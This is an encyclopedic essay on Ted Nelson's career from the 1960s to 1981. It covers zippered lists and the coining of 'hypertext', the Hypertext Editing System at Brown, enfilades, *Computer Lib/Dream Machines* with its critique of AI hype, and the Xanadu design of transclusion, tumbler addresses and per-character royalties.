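# Ted Nelson: hypertext, Computer Lib and Project Xanadu

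## Education and the first hypertext designs, 1955 to 1972

Theodor Holm "Ted" Nelson (born 1937) is an American writer and software designer who coined the words "hypertext" and "hypermedia". Since the 1960s he has worked on Project Xanadu, a design for a worldwide system of linked, quotable and permanently stored documents. Dechow and Struppa (2015), in *Intertwingled*, a collection of essays on his work, credit him with laying the groundwork for today's networks of information. Nelson (2011) notes in *Curriculum Vitae* that many people trace the World Wide Web to his ideas, but says his ideas are "very different".

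When Nelson began, hardly anyone connected computers with writing. Around 1960 computers were machines for calculation, and those with access to them were mostly scientists, engineers and the staff of large organisations. A user typically handed in a deck of punched cards and came back later for a printout. *Crafting the User-Centered Document Interface* (Barnet, 2010) reports that even in the late 1960s the nearest thing to a word processor was the line editor, a tool for entering programs that people sometimes secretly used to write documents. A finance officer at Brown University told a computer scientist there that anyone who wanted to "crank out papers" could use a typewriter.

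The one well-known precedent for a different kind of machine was the memex, which did not involve a digital computer. The American engineer Vannevar Bush described it in "As We May Think", published in *The Atlantic Monthly* in 1945. He imagined a desk that would hold a person's books, records and letters on microfilm and project them onto slanting screens. Its important feature was the trail. The owner would bring up two items side by side and tap a key to join them permanently, so that whenever one was in view a button would recall the other. Many items joined in this way made a trail that the owner could page through like a new book, and any item could belong to any number of trails. Nelson quoted these passages at length twenty years later, remarking that the machine was still unavailable. He also thought that readers had focused on the wrong half of the article, remembering its forecasts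 about searching large collections and neglecting the private file.

### From Swarthmore to Vassar

Nelson entered Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania in 1955 and took a BA in philosophy in 1959. He put much of his energy into experiments with media. Stevens (2023), whose account in *Code and Critique* relies on Nelson's autobiography, *Possiplex*, describes a tiny single-sheet magazine called *The Nothing*. One issue was shaped like a kite, and the reader had to turn, unfold and refold it to get from one drawing or piece of text to the next. Nelson also wrote a rock musical, staged in 1957, and directed a half-hour film comedy. He had no time to write a script for the film, so the actors mimed speech and he planned to add the words afterwards. These student projects may have little bearing on his later work, but the magazine at least involved a problem that stayed with him: how to present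 pieces of writing that have more than one sensible order.

After a year of graduate sociology at the University of Chicago, Nelson moved to Harvard in the autumn of 1960. Stevens says he enrolled in philosophy there, but Nelson lists sociology, in the Department of Social Relations, and his degree was in sociology. He also took a computer course. In a passage Stevens quotes, he later wrote that the public had heard computers were mathematical instruments, and that this was wrong: "The computer was an all-purpose machine". A machine that could be whatever its programmer made it could store text, rearrange it and show it on a screen, so a writer could do without paper. Stevens contrasts Nelson's interest in how the computer might help its user think with the aims of the early artificial intelligence pioneers, who also had computers handling language but wanted to know whether the machine could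 think.

By Nelson's account, he saw the consequences in a rush between October and December 1960: personal computing, electronic documents made partly of material from other documents, and worldwide publishing open to anyone. Stevens reports that by January 1961 Nelson had sketched a "rewrite parlor" for Harvard Square, a café where writers could work on their texts by computer. Nearly all of this is recollection, some of it written down half a century later. The best early support is a line in Nelson's 1965 paper that dates the start of the work to 1960, which confirms the year but not that he had the whole vision at once.

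Nelson took his master's degree in 1963, according to both him and Stevens, or in 1962, according to other accounts. In 1962 and 1963 he worked as a photographer and film-maker at the Miami laboratory of John C. Lilly, who was trying to communicate with dolphins. He taught sociology at Vassar College from 1964 to 1966, and in January 1965 he gave a talk there called "Computers, creativity, and the nature of the written word".

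### Zippered lists

Seven months later, on 24 August 1965, he presented the design to the national conference of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. His paper, *A File Structure for The Complex, The Changing and the Indeterminate*, described "the dream file", which would hold a novelist's or an absent-minded professor's notes and drafts in whatever complicated arrangement the owner liked. Nelson guessed that people spend half their writing time shuffling paper and looking for things already written, though he admitted that nobody had statistics on it. Cost had been an obstacle, but a small computer with a display now cost $37,000 and several people could share it, so the remaining problem was the design.

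Nelson based the design on his view of how people write. He rejected the idea that a good writer makes an outline and then fills it in, and thought most outlines were made up afterward. In his view, a writer tries fragments in different orders, compares them, and finds the real outline late. IBM had just announced a system that stored sections of text, accepted corrections and typed a clean final draft. Nelson called its help with manuscripts cosmetic, because the hard part was over by the time a writer could use it. A useful file would have to help while the writer was still trying out arrangements, so it could not impose one of its own.

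He therefore allowed the file only three kinds of element: entries, lists and links. An entry is any unit the user chooses, such as a phrase, a chapter or a picture. A list is an ordered set of entries, and the same entry may appear in many lists. A link joins an entry in one list to an entry in another. Between any two lists, each entry can link to at most one entry in the other. Two lists linked this way are "zippered". Because the computer records which entries are linked, and not their positions, the user can reorder either list without breaking any links.

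Suppose a writer is working on a history of a river crossing and keeps a list of notes and a list of draft paragraphs.

| Notes | Linked paragraph in the draft |
|---|---|
| N1: the ferry's last trip | D2 |
| N2: the opening of the bridge | D1 |
| N3: a complaint about tolls | none yet |

The draft runs D1, D2, D3, where D3 is a closing paragraph with no linked note. The writer decides to put the ferry first and changes the order to D2, D1, D3. The move doesn't affect the links. D2 and N1 still lead to each other, because the computer can read its table of pairs from either side. On paper, a marginal "see page 1" would now be wrong.

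The writer can also work in the other direction, using an operation Nelson called dynamic outlining, which applies the order of one list to the linked entries in another. If the writer had left the draft alone and applied the order of the notes to it, D2 would have moved ahead of D1, because N1 comes before N2. This lets the writer rearrange a long chapter by rearranging a page of headings. The rule covers only linked entries, however, and Nelson did not explain how the system should place a paragraph such as D3. The one-partner restriction also limits the writer. If the complaint about tolls also bears on D1, the writer cannot link N3 to D1, because D1 already has a partner among the notes. The complaint would have to go into a separate list, perhaps of letters, and be linked from there. Nelson knew he could have permitted links of any number and kind, but he chose the tighter rule because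 he thought people who disliked computers would find it easier to understand.

The same file would keep old drafts. A user could copy a list, rearrange the copy, and still compare the two versions part by part, because links would remain between each original entry and its copy. To save space, the computer would store a variant as a pointer to the original together with the changes. Nelson called this arrangement the Evolutionary List File, and he sketched a command language for it in which nearly every operation could be undone. He had built neither. He said that the language was not fully specified and that whether the system would be useful was "an empirical question".

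### The word "hypertext"

Late in the paper, under the heading "Philosophy", Nelson introduced "hypertext" to mean "a body of written or pictorial material interconnected in such a complex way" that paper could not conveniently present it. The definition does not mention links or computers. In a footnote, he explained that "hyper-" suggests extension and generality, as in "hyperspace", and applies to things that cannot sensibly be arranged in a single sequence. A page with two or three cross-references would hardly meet that standard, but one of Nelson's examples, a collection of all Shakespeare's texts with every variant and commentary, certainly would. He added that film and sound recordings were also single sequences, for mechanical reasons that computers could remove. He proposed the "hyperfilm", a movie that viewers could browse or see in varying sequence, as one of the possible "hypermedia".

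Accounts of the invention of hypertext tend to conflate three dates. Nelson places the idea in 1960. He says he coined the word "hypertext" in 1963, and *A Half-Century Of Hypertext* (2019), a history by Brown University's computer science department, repeats that year, although Barnet gives 1962. The word appeared in print in 1965, the only one of the three dates that rests on a document anyone can check.

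Nelson ended the paper by arguing that categories of knowledge decay, just as physical things do. Political economy and natural history had disappeared as fields, computing had grown from a branch of mathematics into its own subject, and the topic headings that social scientists used in the 1930s already sounded quaint. Specialists in information retrieval, the craft of indexing documents so that others can find them, were looking for a permanent and correct set of codes, which Nelson thought was "fundamentally mistaken". He thought an information system should let its users keep adding new arrangements of old material without first having to dismantle the existing arrangements.

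Nelson's case against permanent classification schemes is persuasive, and his examples are well chosen, but it is weaker against a scheme that librarians revise from time to time. A shared set of headings, even a dated one, lets people find documents that belong to strangers, and the Evolutionary List File has no substitute for that. Nelson said explicitly that the user, not the machine, should draw the connections. This suits a historian writing a single book, but it is much less clear who would do the linking for "the world's written knowledge", which he thought a hypertext might gradually take in.

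### Harcourt Brace and the name Xanadu

In 1966 Nelson left Vassar for the publisher Harcourt, Brace & World, where he was a technology consultant and sometimes an assistant to its president, William Jovanovich. There he wrote an unpublished paper on text that stretches to show the reader more or less detail in the same place on the screen. That year he also began calling his larger project Xanadu, after the palace in Coleridge's poem "Kubla Khan". Müller-Prove's bibliography, in *Ted Nelson Media Center*, lists a "Xanadu66 Manual" dated 23 December 1966.

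Nelson's plans had grown considerably since the ACM paper. According to Brown CS, they included windows, undo, stored versions, conditional branching, and the comparison of related texts on an interactive screen, at a time when hardly anyone was doing even simple text editing interactively. Nelson had a manual but no programmers or computer.

### The Hypertext Editing System

Nelson found both through Andries van Dam, an old acquaintance from Swarthmore. Van Dam had played a bit part in the musical but had heard nothing there about computers and writing. They ran into each other at a computer conference in the spring of 1967, when van Dam was teaching at Brown, in Rhode Island. He had got an IBM 2250 for graphics research, a light-pen display that cost, by his recollection, about a quarter of a million dollars. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Andries “Andy” van Dam* (2008),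 he recalled how Nelson talked him into using it for hypertext instead, as a "bootleg project" that undergraduates programmed in their spare time. Nelson travelled to Brown at his own expense.

Van Dam had written his doctoral thesis using Multilist, a storage system that files one item on many lists at once. Nelson had named Multilist in the 1965 paper as the existing system closest to his own design.

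Work on the Hypertext Editing System, or HES, began in the autumn of 1967. It ran in 128 of the mainframe's 512 kilobytes of memory. The user pointed at a stretch of text with the light pen and pressed a key to insert, delete, move or copy it. As Nelson required, text had no fixed lines or maximum length. To make a link, the user pointed to its source and then to its destination, and an asterisk marked the spot on the screen. Links ran only one way, but readers could retrace their steps. Nelson considers this "back button" his best-known design and says he had to fight for it. Van Dam confirms that HES had the feature but doesn't say whose idea it was. He explained in his *Hypertext '87 Keynote Address* that HES also let a passage appear by reference in several places, so a lawyer who corrected a standard clause once would see it change everywhere. This closely resembles what Nelson later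 called transclusion.

To show what the links were for, Nelson assembled a web of patents on electroplating, joined by their cross-references and by several indexes. He could find his way around it, but some of the others could not, and van Dam remembered it as an early case of readers getting lost in hypertext. In early 1968 the team took HES to *The New York Times* and to Time/Life, whose staff admired it but said it would be ten years before anyone there wrote at a screen. That was a little too cautious, since the Long Island paper *Newsday* had its editors at terminals by the mid-1970s. IBM meanwhile took up the project, began paying the students, and later sold HES to the Apollo team in Houston without telling van Dam or Nelson. The Apollo team used it to produce documentation for the Moon flights.

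HES was a considerable success for a first attempt, but Nelson disliked it. It was meant from the start for both hypertext and the production of printed documents, and van Dam's team put a lot of work into printing. They added formatting codes, a connection to IBM's printing program, and hidden joins called splices, which set the order in which a branching text was printed. Nelson held that hypertext was by definition unprintable. In a 1999 interview, he told Barnet that the team had built a word processor with linking facilities, which she says he thought trivialised the idea.

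Van Dam's defence is that he had documents to produce and had to persuade a sceptical university and a sponsor that handling text on a computer was worthwhile. Nelson had no team of his own so, as van Dam told the Computer History Museum, "he was stuck with us". Van Dam called HES a "first pancake" and conceded that it realised little of what Nelson had in mind.

Nelson's position on printing was less consistent than it sounds. In his 1965 ACM paper, he had promised to help a writer "through to the final draft" and had written respectfully of using the system with only a line printer. A writer in 1965 wanted a manuscript at the end. Compared with the design in that paper, HES lacked links that could be followed from both ends, parallel drafts kept in step with one another, and an outline that could reorder the text. Those were serious omissions, and splices for the printer did not fix them,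 but a team could have added the missing features and still supported printing. Van Dam's next system, FRESS, which he built without Nelson, had two-way links and a structural overview in which a user could rearrange the text, and scholars at Brown printed books and syllabuses from it.

Nelson has since blamed HES for the one-way links of later systems, including the Web. Van Dam answers that the people who designed those systems never studied HES. If he is right, HES may have had one-way links first, but it didn't lead later systems to adopt them.

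Nelson planned one more demonstration, which would have put Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Pale Fire* (1962) on the screen, but it was never given. The book is a 999-line poem with a foreword, commentary and index by a deluded editor, who keeps sending the reader from one note to another. Rowberry, in *Vladimir Nabokov’s Pale Fire*, counted 504 explicit cross-references in it. He dates the plan to 1969 and says that Nelson obtained permission to use the book, but according to Design Observer (2018), IBM obtained it from Nabokov's publisher, Putnam. IBM wanted something to show at a conference, and according to Toohey (2026), in *Could a Nabokov novel have been the 'father of all hypertext demos'?*, the novel was replaced by something "more technical-looking".

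Rowberry suggests that a *Pale Fire* demonstration might have ranked with the famous one of December 1968, in which the engineer Douglas Engelbart showed the mouse, linked text and shared editing to a large audience of computer scientists. That seems generous, because Engelbart's audience saw several new abilities working together, whereas the editors at Time/Life had balked at the very idea of typing on a screen, and a difficult novel would not obviously have won them over. Still, *Pale Fire* was an excellent choice for illustrating hypertext, and better than electroplating, because readers have a reason to follow its references, which is to catch the fictional editor lying.

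The partnership ended in 1968 or 1969. Nelson, van Dam and two men from IBM had spent about six months planning a company to sell a new system that would combine their ideas, and had talked to an investor, but they could not agree on who owned what.

### Hypertyper and the first enfilade

By then Nelson was running a small consultancy in New York, with IBM and Brown among its clients, and advising Bell Laboratories on hypertext for defence purposes. His next attempt to build his own system was Hypertyper, which had a text editor called JOT. This time he had programmers working to his design, which had a new foundation he called the enfilade and dates to 1971 and 1972.

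An enfilade is a tree that stores a text in pieces. The Hypertext Editing System (HES) had already edited text by changing pointers to it instead of moving the characters. After many such changes, it is hard to find one's place in a long document. Each branch of an enfilade records only how much text is below it, not that text's position in the document.

For example, the words "the ferry left early on Sunday" can be stored in a tree with two branches. The left branch holds "the ferry " and "left early ", which total 21 characters including spaces, and the right branch holds "on Sunday ", which has 10. To find character 25, the program skips the 21 characters in the left branch and counts 4 into the right, reaching the "S" of "Sunday". If the writer moves the last phrase to the front, the program swaps the two branches without copying or renumbering any letters, and the text becomes "on Sunday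 the ferry left early". The "S" is now character 4 of the whole text, and the program finds it by the same counting, starting with the 10-character branch.

An enfilade saves no work on a text of six words. In a book, an ordinary program that moved a chapter might have to shift or renumber all the text between its old and new positions, while an enfilade needs new totals only on the branches above the places where the writer cut and pasted. Nelson had required in 1965 that a writer be able to rearrange anything at any time and keep every version, and the enfilade was the beginning of a method for this that would stay fast as the text grew.

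Two programmers wrote versions of this first enfilade, the "Model T", in parallel. Cal Daniels wrote his in Algol on a Nova minicomputer that Nelson had rented, and Jonathan Ridgway wrote his in Fortran on an IBM 1130. Nelson says their work was meant to be the foundation for a Xanadu prototype. In 1972 the money ran out, and he had to return the Nova before Daniels could finish the demonstration.

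## Computer Lib/Dream Machines and Nelson's view of artificial intelligence, 1973 to 1978

In 1973 Nelson began teaching at the University of Illinois at Chicago Circle, first as a lecturer in art and then in computer education. By his account, the university had invited him to work on PLATO, its system for teaching at computer terminals. He refused because students could not create content on it, and wrote a book instead.

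The book complicates that explanation. In *Dream Machines* (1974), the half about screens, Nelson showed an art student who was apparently programming a space game on PLATO and had made a film about the movement of the continents by shooting it straight off the PLATO screen. Purists objected that PLATO was not meant for this. "So?" Nelson wrote. Some students did make things on PLATO, but they were programmers. His complaint better fits students taking ordinary computer lessons, who could do little except answer the questions the lesson's author had written.

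### Two books in one binding

Nelson self-published *Computer Lib / Dream Machines* in 1974 and sold it by post for $7. It is two books bound back to back, one upside down, so it has two front covers. *Computer Lib*, with a raised fist on its cover, explains computers to people who have never used one. *Dream Machines*, subtitled "New Freedoms Through Computer Screens", is about what computers could do for writing, pictures and teaching. Nelson called the first half "a come-on" for the second because he thought readers who knew more about computers would be more open to his ideas about screens.

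Nelson wrote in a hurry, in the manner of a photography magazine or, as he put it, a letter to a nephew. The type was so small that he apologised for it in a later printing. The binders had also misassembled many copies, so he told buyers to check the page numbers on the *Computer Lib* side. Anyone who found "DM" among them had "a lemon" and could exchange it.

Nelson was in a hurry because computers were spreading while most people knew nothing about them. "Any nitwit can understand computers, and many do," he began, but the specialists had become a priesthood who answered questions in jargon or not at all. Even members of Congress complained that they could not get information from the government's computers. Nelson did not think the specialists had planned this. He wrote that if computing had grown out of the telegraph, librarians might have hoarded it just as jealously.

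### "The computer" as an excuse

Nelson's main argument in *Computer Lib* is that a computer has no character of its own. It can do any task that someone can specify exactly, in whatever style its programmers choose. Nelson thought it no more inhuman than a toaster or a bathtub. He believed people had made up the image of "the computer" as cold, sterile and oppressive, and that some of them then used this image to justify making others do things in rigid ways.

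Nelson called the abuse of this myth "cybercrud", which he defined as "putting things over on people using computers". One example he gave was the promise that computers would bring science to government, for instance by redrawing election districts. A program that draws districts has to follow somebody's rule about what makes a good district, and calling the result scientific hides the fact that a person chose the rule.

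Nelson wrote in *Computer Lib* that the public should stop being angry at computers in the abstract and "start being mad at the people who make inconvenient systems". He suggested complaining politely at first and perhaps holding sit-ins later, and compared bad systems to air pollution, for which citizens had begun to hold General Motors responsible. He also told journalists to explain a program's basic approach in three clear sentences, pay little attention to whose computer it ran on, and never write "a malfunctioning computer" when the machine had correctly followed a faulty program.

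This is sound advice for anyone facing a clerk who blames the computer for a wrong bill. It is harder to apply to a system that many people have changed over many years, where no one person chose the rule that causes the trouble. Nelson partly recognised this difficulty. In *Dream Machines* he feared that the designs of the 1970s might "lock us in", meaning that they could keep constraining people even when nobody still intended them to.

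### Letting the student steer

Nelson's most detailed case for giving users control is about schools. The book reprints his September 1970 article "No More Teachers' Dirty Looks", which attacked computer-assisted instruction. In these lessons, the computer usually showed a short item, asked a question, and chose the next item based on the answer, with remarks such as "Very good. Now, Johnny". Nelson thought this format came from the decision to imitate a conversation. A program can carry on a dialogue only if somebody has worked out the possible sequences in advance, which means chopping the material into items. Lesson writers then had to test every route through the items, which is why everyone found the lessons hard to write.

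Nelson proposed to drop the conversation and let students move freely through the material, asking for a test when ready. On one imagined screen, the choices included "Explain the big picture", "So far I'm bored" and "Tell me a relevant joke". On another, the student would turn an angle with a light pen and watch bars for its trigonometric functions rise and fall. "Stretchtext", which he had first described at Harcourt, would grow longer or shorter as the reader moved a throttle. Nelson intended Project Xanadu to run all this on a minicomputer.

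Nelson had no trials to support the scheme. His best evidence was a club of teenagers in Princeton, New Jersey, called the R.E.S.I.S.T.O.R.S., who taught each other, wrote programs to a professional standard, and advised him on Xanadu when computer professionals would not. Nelson called them "an existence proof". They did show that such students exist, but they had chosen to join a computer club, so they are weaker evidence for how the scheme would work in a class where many pupils did not want to be there. Nelson conceded that free choice might produce lopsided specialists, though he preferred them to apathetic all-rounders, and that drill by computer was good for acquiring skills.

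The scheme rested on Nelson's view that everything connects with everything else, so that no division into topics is natural. He coined the word "intertwingled" for this. In 1965 he had argued only that categories decay. Now he wrote that there are no "subjects" at all, that the divisions are "a matter of tradition and administrative convenience", and that no order of learning is necessary. The claim about order goes too far, because a reader who cannot multiply will get little from a page of algebra, however many links lead to it. Nelson himself assumed that learning some things first helps when he remarked that readers who knew about computers would be readier for *Dream Machines*.

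### Fantics

Nelson called the skill that designers of such screens would need "fantics", the "art and science of getting ideas across, both emotionally and cognitively". He included emotion because readers always receive feelings along with information. For example, the writer of a ponderous technical manual may mean to convey competence but instead convince the reader that he has no imagination.

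His other reason was that the conventions of a medium are partly inventions. Radio technology supplies a continuous stream of sound, and broadcasters added the programme, the serial and the theme song. Nelson compared this with a state putting up "Route 37" signs along some existing roads, which eventually leads to a Route 37 Merchants' Association. On paper and film, the physical material had at least suggested which conventions would work. A computer screen could slide, fold or enlarge its contents in any way, so designers had to choose, and Nelson thought engineers were choosing without noticing. He printed a contrasting opinion beside the essay, from a research leader at Western Electric who held that computer graphics made nothing newly possible and succeeded when it saved more than it cost.

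In an introduction to excerpts from the book, Noah Wardrip-Fruin calls these pages "founding documents" for the study of human-computer interaction. That is generous, since Nelson was also reporting on earlier work by Engelbart and Ivan Sutherland, a pioneer of drawing on screens. Nelson's own contribution was to insist that such design belonged with film-making and magazine layout, and that a committee of technical specialists would do it badly.

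### The God-Builders

An earlier section of *Dream Machines*, "The God-Builders", covers artificial intelligence. Nelson grouped it with computer-assisted instruction and information retrieval as fields that mattered less for their results than for how far they had "confused and intimidated people". He wrote that when anyone doubted these fields could reach their grandest goals, the stock reply was "We don't know how to do that yet". He advised asking in return, "How do you know you ever will?"

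Nelson wrote that artificial intelligence in principle means simulating the processes of mind by any means at all. In practice, he wrote, it had become a label for "systems that amaze, astound, mystify" and that nobody can easily explain. He called it "an ever-receding frontier" because a technique stops looking intelligent to people once they understand it well. This is a good observation about the label, which on this account depends as much on the audience's ignorance as on the machine's ability. It does not establish that the machines lack intelligence, just as a complete explanation of how the brain works would not show that people lack it.

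Demonstrations made the public's confusion worse. Several people told Nelson they had seen on television that computers could write television scripts. The computer program had in fact chosen at random whether the good guy or the bad man got shot, and actors in cowboy outfits had performed both endings. At the Jewish Museum in New York in 1970, a group from MIT showed a machine that stacked blocks in a glass pen full of gerbils. Nelson thought controlling the stacking with a minicomputer was quite an achievement, but the exhibitors did not explain that. They presented the exhibit as an experiment in the interaction of living creatures with a self-improving environment, and visitors told each other it was science.

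Nelson held that computers do not think. He wrote that anyone who had used one could see that "they just don't work like minds". A person sees a drawing of a square at once, whereas a program has to search its stored data step by step to find out what is there. He concluded that the more we know about computers, the more impressive the brain becomes. Enthusiasts answered that the brain is a machine. Nelson replied that the universe presumably is too, "and we're never going to build one of those, either". His reply is more a joke than an argument, since the size of the universe is no reason to think a brain can't be imitated.

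Nelson wrote much better about particular programs. He explained how a chess program by Richard Greenblatt tried out patterns of moves, scored them against records of past games, and discarded those that led nowhere. He also explained ELIZA, a program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychotherapist. If the user typed a sentence beginning "I am", ELIZA asked how long the user had been that way. If the user typed the word "mother", it asked about the family. Nelson wrote that the program understood nothing and was "merely acting out the bag of tricks" that Weizenbaum had thought up, so the credit belonged to Weizenbaum. Many people would not believe this even after hearing the tricks explained, and some who did understand them still used the program for company.

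Nelson disliked talking to machines. He had once tried a conversational program, which responded to his simplest sentences with apologies and confusion while its author promised that it would improve. "Who needs it?" he thought. He did not mind a program that understood a small vocabulary with known limits, and he admired JOSS, an early interactive language, for answering any unacceptable input with "eh?". He thought a program that talked freely would be a strain, because the user could not know what principles it followed. He argued that making it as clever as a person would not remove the strain, because people always have to adjust to each other too.

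### A warning or a debunking?

The title of the pages refers to what Nelson thought some researchers wanted. He thought some hoped to build servants that would read our minds, some wanted servants that would take over and enforce human morality whether we liked it or not, and some wanted masters. After one ACM meeting, a man in a bar told him that the purpose of it all was to create the master race that would replace us. Nelson had also read that the computer scientist Fred Brooks considered HAL 9000, the treacherous computer in the film *2001*, a model of how computers should be. Nelson found it hard to believe that anyone could think so.

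Nelson thought that anyone who supposed people were close to imitating human intelligence, "let alone surpassing and superseding it", had been fooled or was in the grip of a private dream. He speculated that the dreamers wanted imaginary playmates or had mixed feelings about authority. He knew of men who took millions from the Department of Defense and said privately that they would build a machine clever enough to play with their children. He remarked that these men did not play with their children themselves because they were playing with computers. Some of his writing still sounds like a warning. In *Computer Lib*, he wrote "Worried? Good." after telling readers they might have heard that computers would become our mentors and companions, perhaps lulling us to sleep like HAL.

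So Nelson was mostly objecting to hype. He worried about researchers who wanted power over others and a public too impressed to question them. He also wrote in earnest about the end of humanity, but from a cause other than artificial intelligence. He told readers that the human race might have only a short time left even without a war, and referred them to the Club of Rome, the group behind a famous study of the limits to economic growth, which used a computer to help people see the danger.

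Nelson did not want artificial intelligence research stopped, either. He thought it had produced useful tricks for the rest of computing, and compared it to menthol, a little of which may improve things. He also liked some of the researchers, including the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask, whom he called "one of the maddest mad scientists I have ever met" and one of the nicest.

Nelson's main disagreement with artificial intelligence researchers was about what computers were for. He wanted screens that would "restructure and light up the mental life of mankind" while the person in front of them did the thinking. J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist who had written a book on future libraries, wanted systems that would digest what was known in a field and talk with the reader, whereas Nelson preferred to show the reader the texts. He pointed out that a timetable on a screen is simpler than a program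 that can answer a question about the next plane to LaGuardia. He also saw a problem with machines that give one answer, because in the most interesting subjects authors claim opposing facts in support of opposite conclusions.

That last objection has held up better than his forecasts. He wrote that a system able to say what Hegel thought about determinism was "some ways away, to put it mildly", and current AI models answer such questions routinely. He also reported that the hope of creating a person by simulating neurons was "about dead". No one has done so, but artificial neural networks, which descend from that research, are the basis of today's models. A reader who asks one of these models about Hegel still has reason to want the books its answer depends on and the scholars who disagree with it.

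Nelson also compared computers with typewriters, which carry out what their user intends. A recent result does not fit the comparison. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a short paper, signed by its AI model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?", in *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* (December 2026), reports that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every bounded linear operator (roughly, a well-behaved transformation) on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space must map some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. The model constructed an operator that does not. A typist already has the words, but nobody had this counterexample,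 and no programmer had put it into the machine the way Weizenbaum put in ELIZA's response to "mother". The comparison may still be fair for purposes, since people can want a theorem and set a machine to look for it, but it does not explain where the content comes from.

The model was thinking, if thinking means working out something new and correct by reasoning. The proof is not evidence about whether the model experienced or felt anything, because it would be just as valid whatever had found it. It also doesn't show whether the model works the way a human mind does, as Nelson denied the computers of 1974 did.

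### Success, a shop and a second edition

In a supplement to a 1975 printing, Nelson wrote of the book's "surprise success" and of his shock that dozens of university classes had adopted it, when he had meant to bypass the computer establishment. Howard Rheingold, quoted by dusan (2012) on the archive site Monoskop, called it "the best-selling underground manifesto of the microcomputer revolution". Neither remark includes a sales figure, but the self-published book had clearly found readers, since it was reprinted within about a year.

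*Computer Lib* was also well timed. At the end of 1974, the cover of *Popular Electronics* featured the Altair 8800, a computer that readers could build at home for about $400. Nelson used most of his supplement to report what followed: clubs with a hundred people at each meeting, a rush of new magazines, and companies with names like those of rock groups. In 1977 he helped found a computer shop in Evanston, Illinois, called the Itty Bitty Machine Company, whose initials match IBM's. That year he also published *The Home Computer Revolution*, a book on the machines that such shops had begun to sell.

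Later writers have credited *Computer Lib* with a large part in that revolution. The Internet Archive's page on the book quotes Steven Levy's *Hackers*, which calls it "the epic of the computer revolution, the bible of the hacker dream". Microsoft Press published a second edition in 1987 with a foreword by Stewart Brand, whose *Whole Earth Catalog* had inspired the original. Brand called Nelson the Tom Paine of the personal computer, who had rallied readers to a cause many of them had not known they had.

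The comparison works if it is about the book's effect on readers. The Altair existed because of a cheap Intel chip, and Nelson thought its arrival was probably the event that had brought the computer underground together. Mitch Kapor, who later designed the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3, describes the book's effect on him in a tribute printed beside Wardrip-Fruin's introduction. He was a junior programmer when he came across *Computer Lib* one night in Harvard Square. He says that it sustained him until he could buy an Apple II and pointed him towards a career in a field that did not yet exist.

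## Literary Machines and the attempt to build Xanadu, 1979 to 1992

*Computer Lib* brought Nelson the programmers he had lacked since 1972. Roger Gregory, who repaired machines at a used-computer shop in Ann Arbor, Michigan, got to know Nelson when he phoned the shop to offer a thousand copies of the book for a minicomputer. Mark Miller had read it as a first-year student at Yale. In 1979 Nelson called them to Swarthmore, where Gregory rented a house for a group that also included Stuart Greene, Eric Hill and Roland King. Wolf (1995), in the long *Wired* article *The Curse of Xanadu*, reports that they meant to finish the software in one summer. They spent most of it at blackboards, arguing about how to store text, and wrote some code in August. By Nelson's account, everyone had accepted a specification by the end of the summer, and the full design, later known as xu88, took about two more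 years.

The main difficulty was speed. A link might lead to any passage in any document, so the computer had to find any passage quickly, however large the collection grew. The group extended the enfilade, the tree that Nelson's earlier programmers had used to store text, into what they called General Enfilade Theory. Nelson became convinced that the system could grow forever without slowing down unacceptably. The idea is reasonable if one counts only the steps in a search. If every branch of a tree divides into ten, finding one passage among a million takes six steps, and finding one among a billion takes only nine. But some of those steps might involve a distant machine, and the group could not test the design at scale. Gregory was working on a borrowed home computer, and then on one with a ten-megabyte disk. The group also kept the enfilade a trade secret, so other computer scientists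 could not check the claim.

### The system in *Literary Machines*

Nelson published the Xanadu design in *Literary Machines* in 1981 and revised the book in 1987. The revised edition has seven Chapter Ones, one Chapter Two and seven Chapter Threes, and he advised readers to pick a One, read Two, pick a Three, and start again. His premise, which Stevens quotes, was that literature is already "an ongoing system of interconnecting documents". Authors quote, answer and allude to one another, but on paper the reader has to track down the other text. Nelson wanted a computer network to maintain those connections.

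Suppose someone writes an essay on indecision and quotes the "To be, or not to be" soliloquy from *Hamlet*. With an ordinary word processor, the essayist copies the lines, and the copy has no connection to the play. In Xanadu, the network stores *Hamlet* under its own address. It stores the essay as the essayist's own sentences and an instruction to show the soliloquy from *Hamlet* between them. The reader sees a continuous essay and can go from the quoted lines to the whole play. Nelson had been designing this kind of quotation for years before he coined the word "transclusion" for it in 1987.

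The same method lets the system keep every version. A version is an ordered list of passages, so the system stores a revision as a new list plus any new text.

| Version of the essay | Contents, in order |
|---|---|
| First | opening, lines from *Hamlet*, conclusion |
| Second | lines from *Hamlet*, opening, new paragraph, conclusion |

Here the system adds one paragraph to its store and leaves everything else in place. A reader can still open the first version or compare the two side by side. If an editor later corrects a spelling in *Hamlet*, the system adds a new version of the play, and the essay still shows the lines its author chose because nobody can withdraw the text it quotes.

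A link, unlike a transclusion, joins two passages without placing either inside the other. A theatre historian might write a note on how actors have delivered the soliloquy and link it to those lines, although she has no control over the text of the play. Someone reading *Hamlet* could then ask what other documents connect to the speech and would find both the historian's note and the essay. The link is two-way and, like the links between zippered lists, survives any rearrangement of the text.

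All this requires a permanent address for every character in the collection. Gregory and Miller devised such an address and called it a tumbler. A simplified, invented example is 1.7.0.4.0.12.3.0.1600, in which the zeros are dividers. The other numbers identify machine 1.7, author 4 on that machine, version 3 of that author's document 12, and character 1,600 in that version. Adding a length identifies a passage, so a reader can quote or link to any stretch of text, whether or not its author had marked it. A variant of version 12.3 can be numbered 12.3.1, and a variant of that can be numbered 12.3.1.1, so new documents can always be added without renumbering existing ones.

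Because the system records where each passage came from, it can also direct payment to the passage's author. Nelson explained, in a passage quoted in *The Electronic Labyrinth*, an online guide to hypertext, that when someone reads a quotation, "the customer is buying the fragments from the original author." Shakespeare's heirs collect nothing, so suppose the essayist had quoted a living playwright's reworking of the soliloquy instead. To use invented figures, say the reworking makes up 2,000 of the essay's 10,000 characters, the royalty for reading the essay is ten cents, and every character costs the same. The playwright receives two cents and the essayist eight. If a third writer then transcludes half of the playwright's passage from the essay, each reader of the new piece pays the playwright one cent for it and the essayist nothing.

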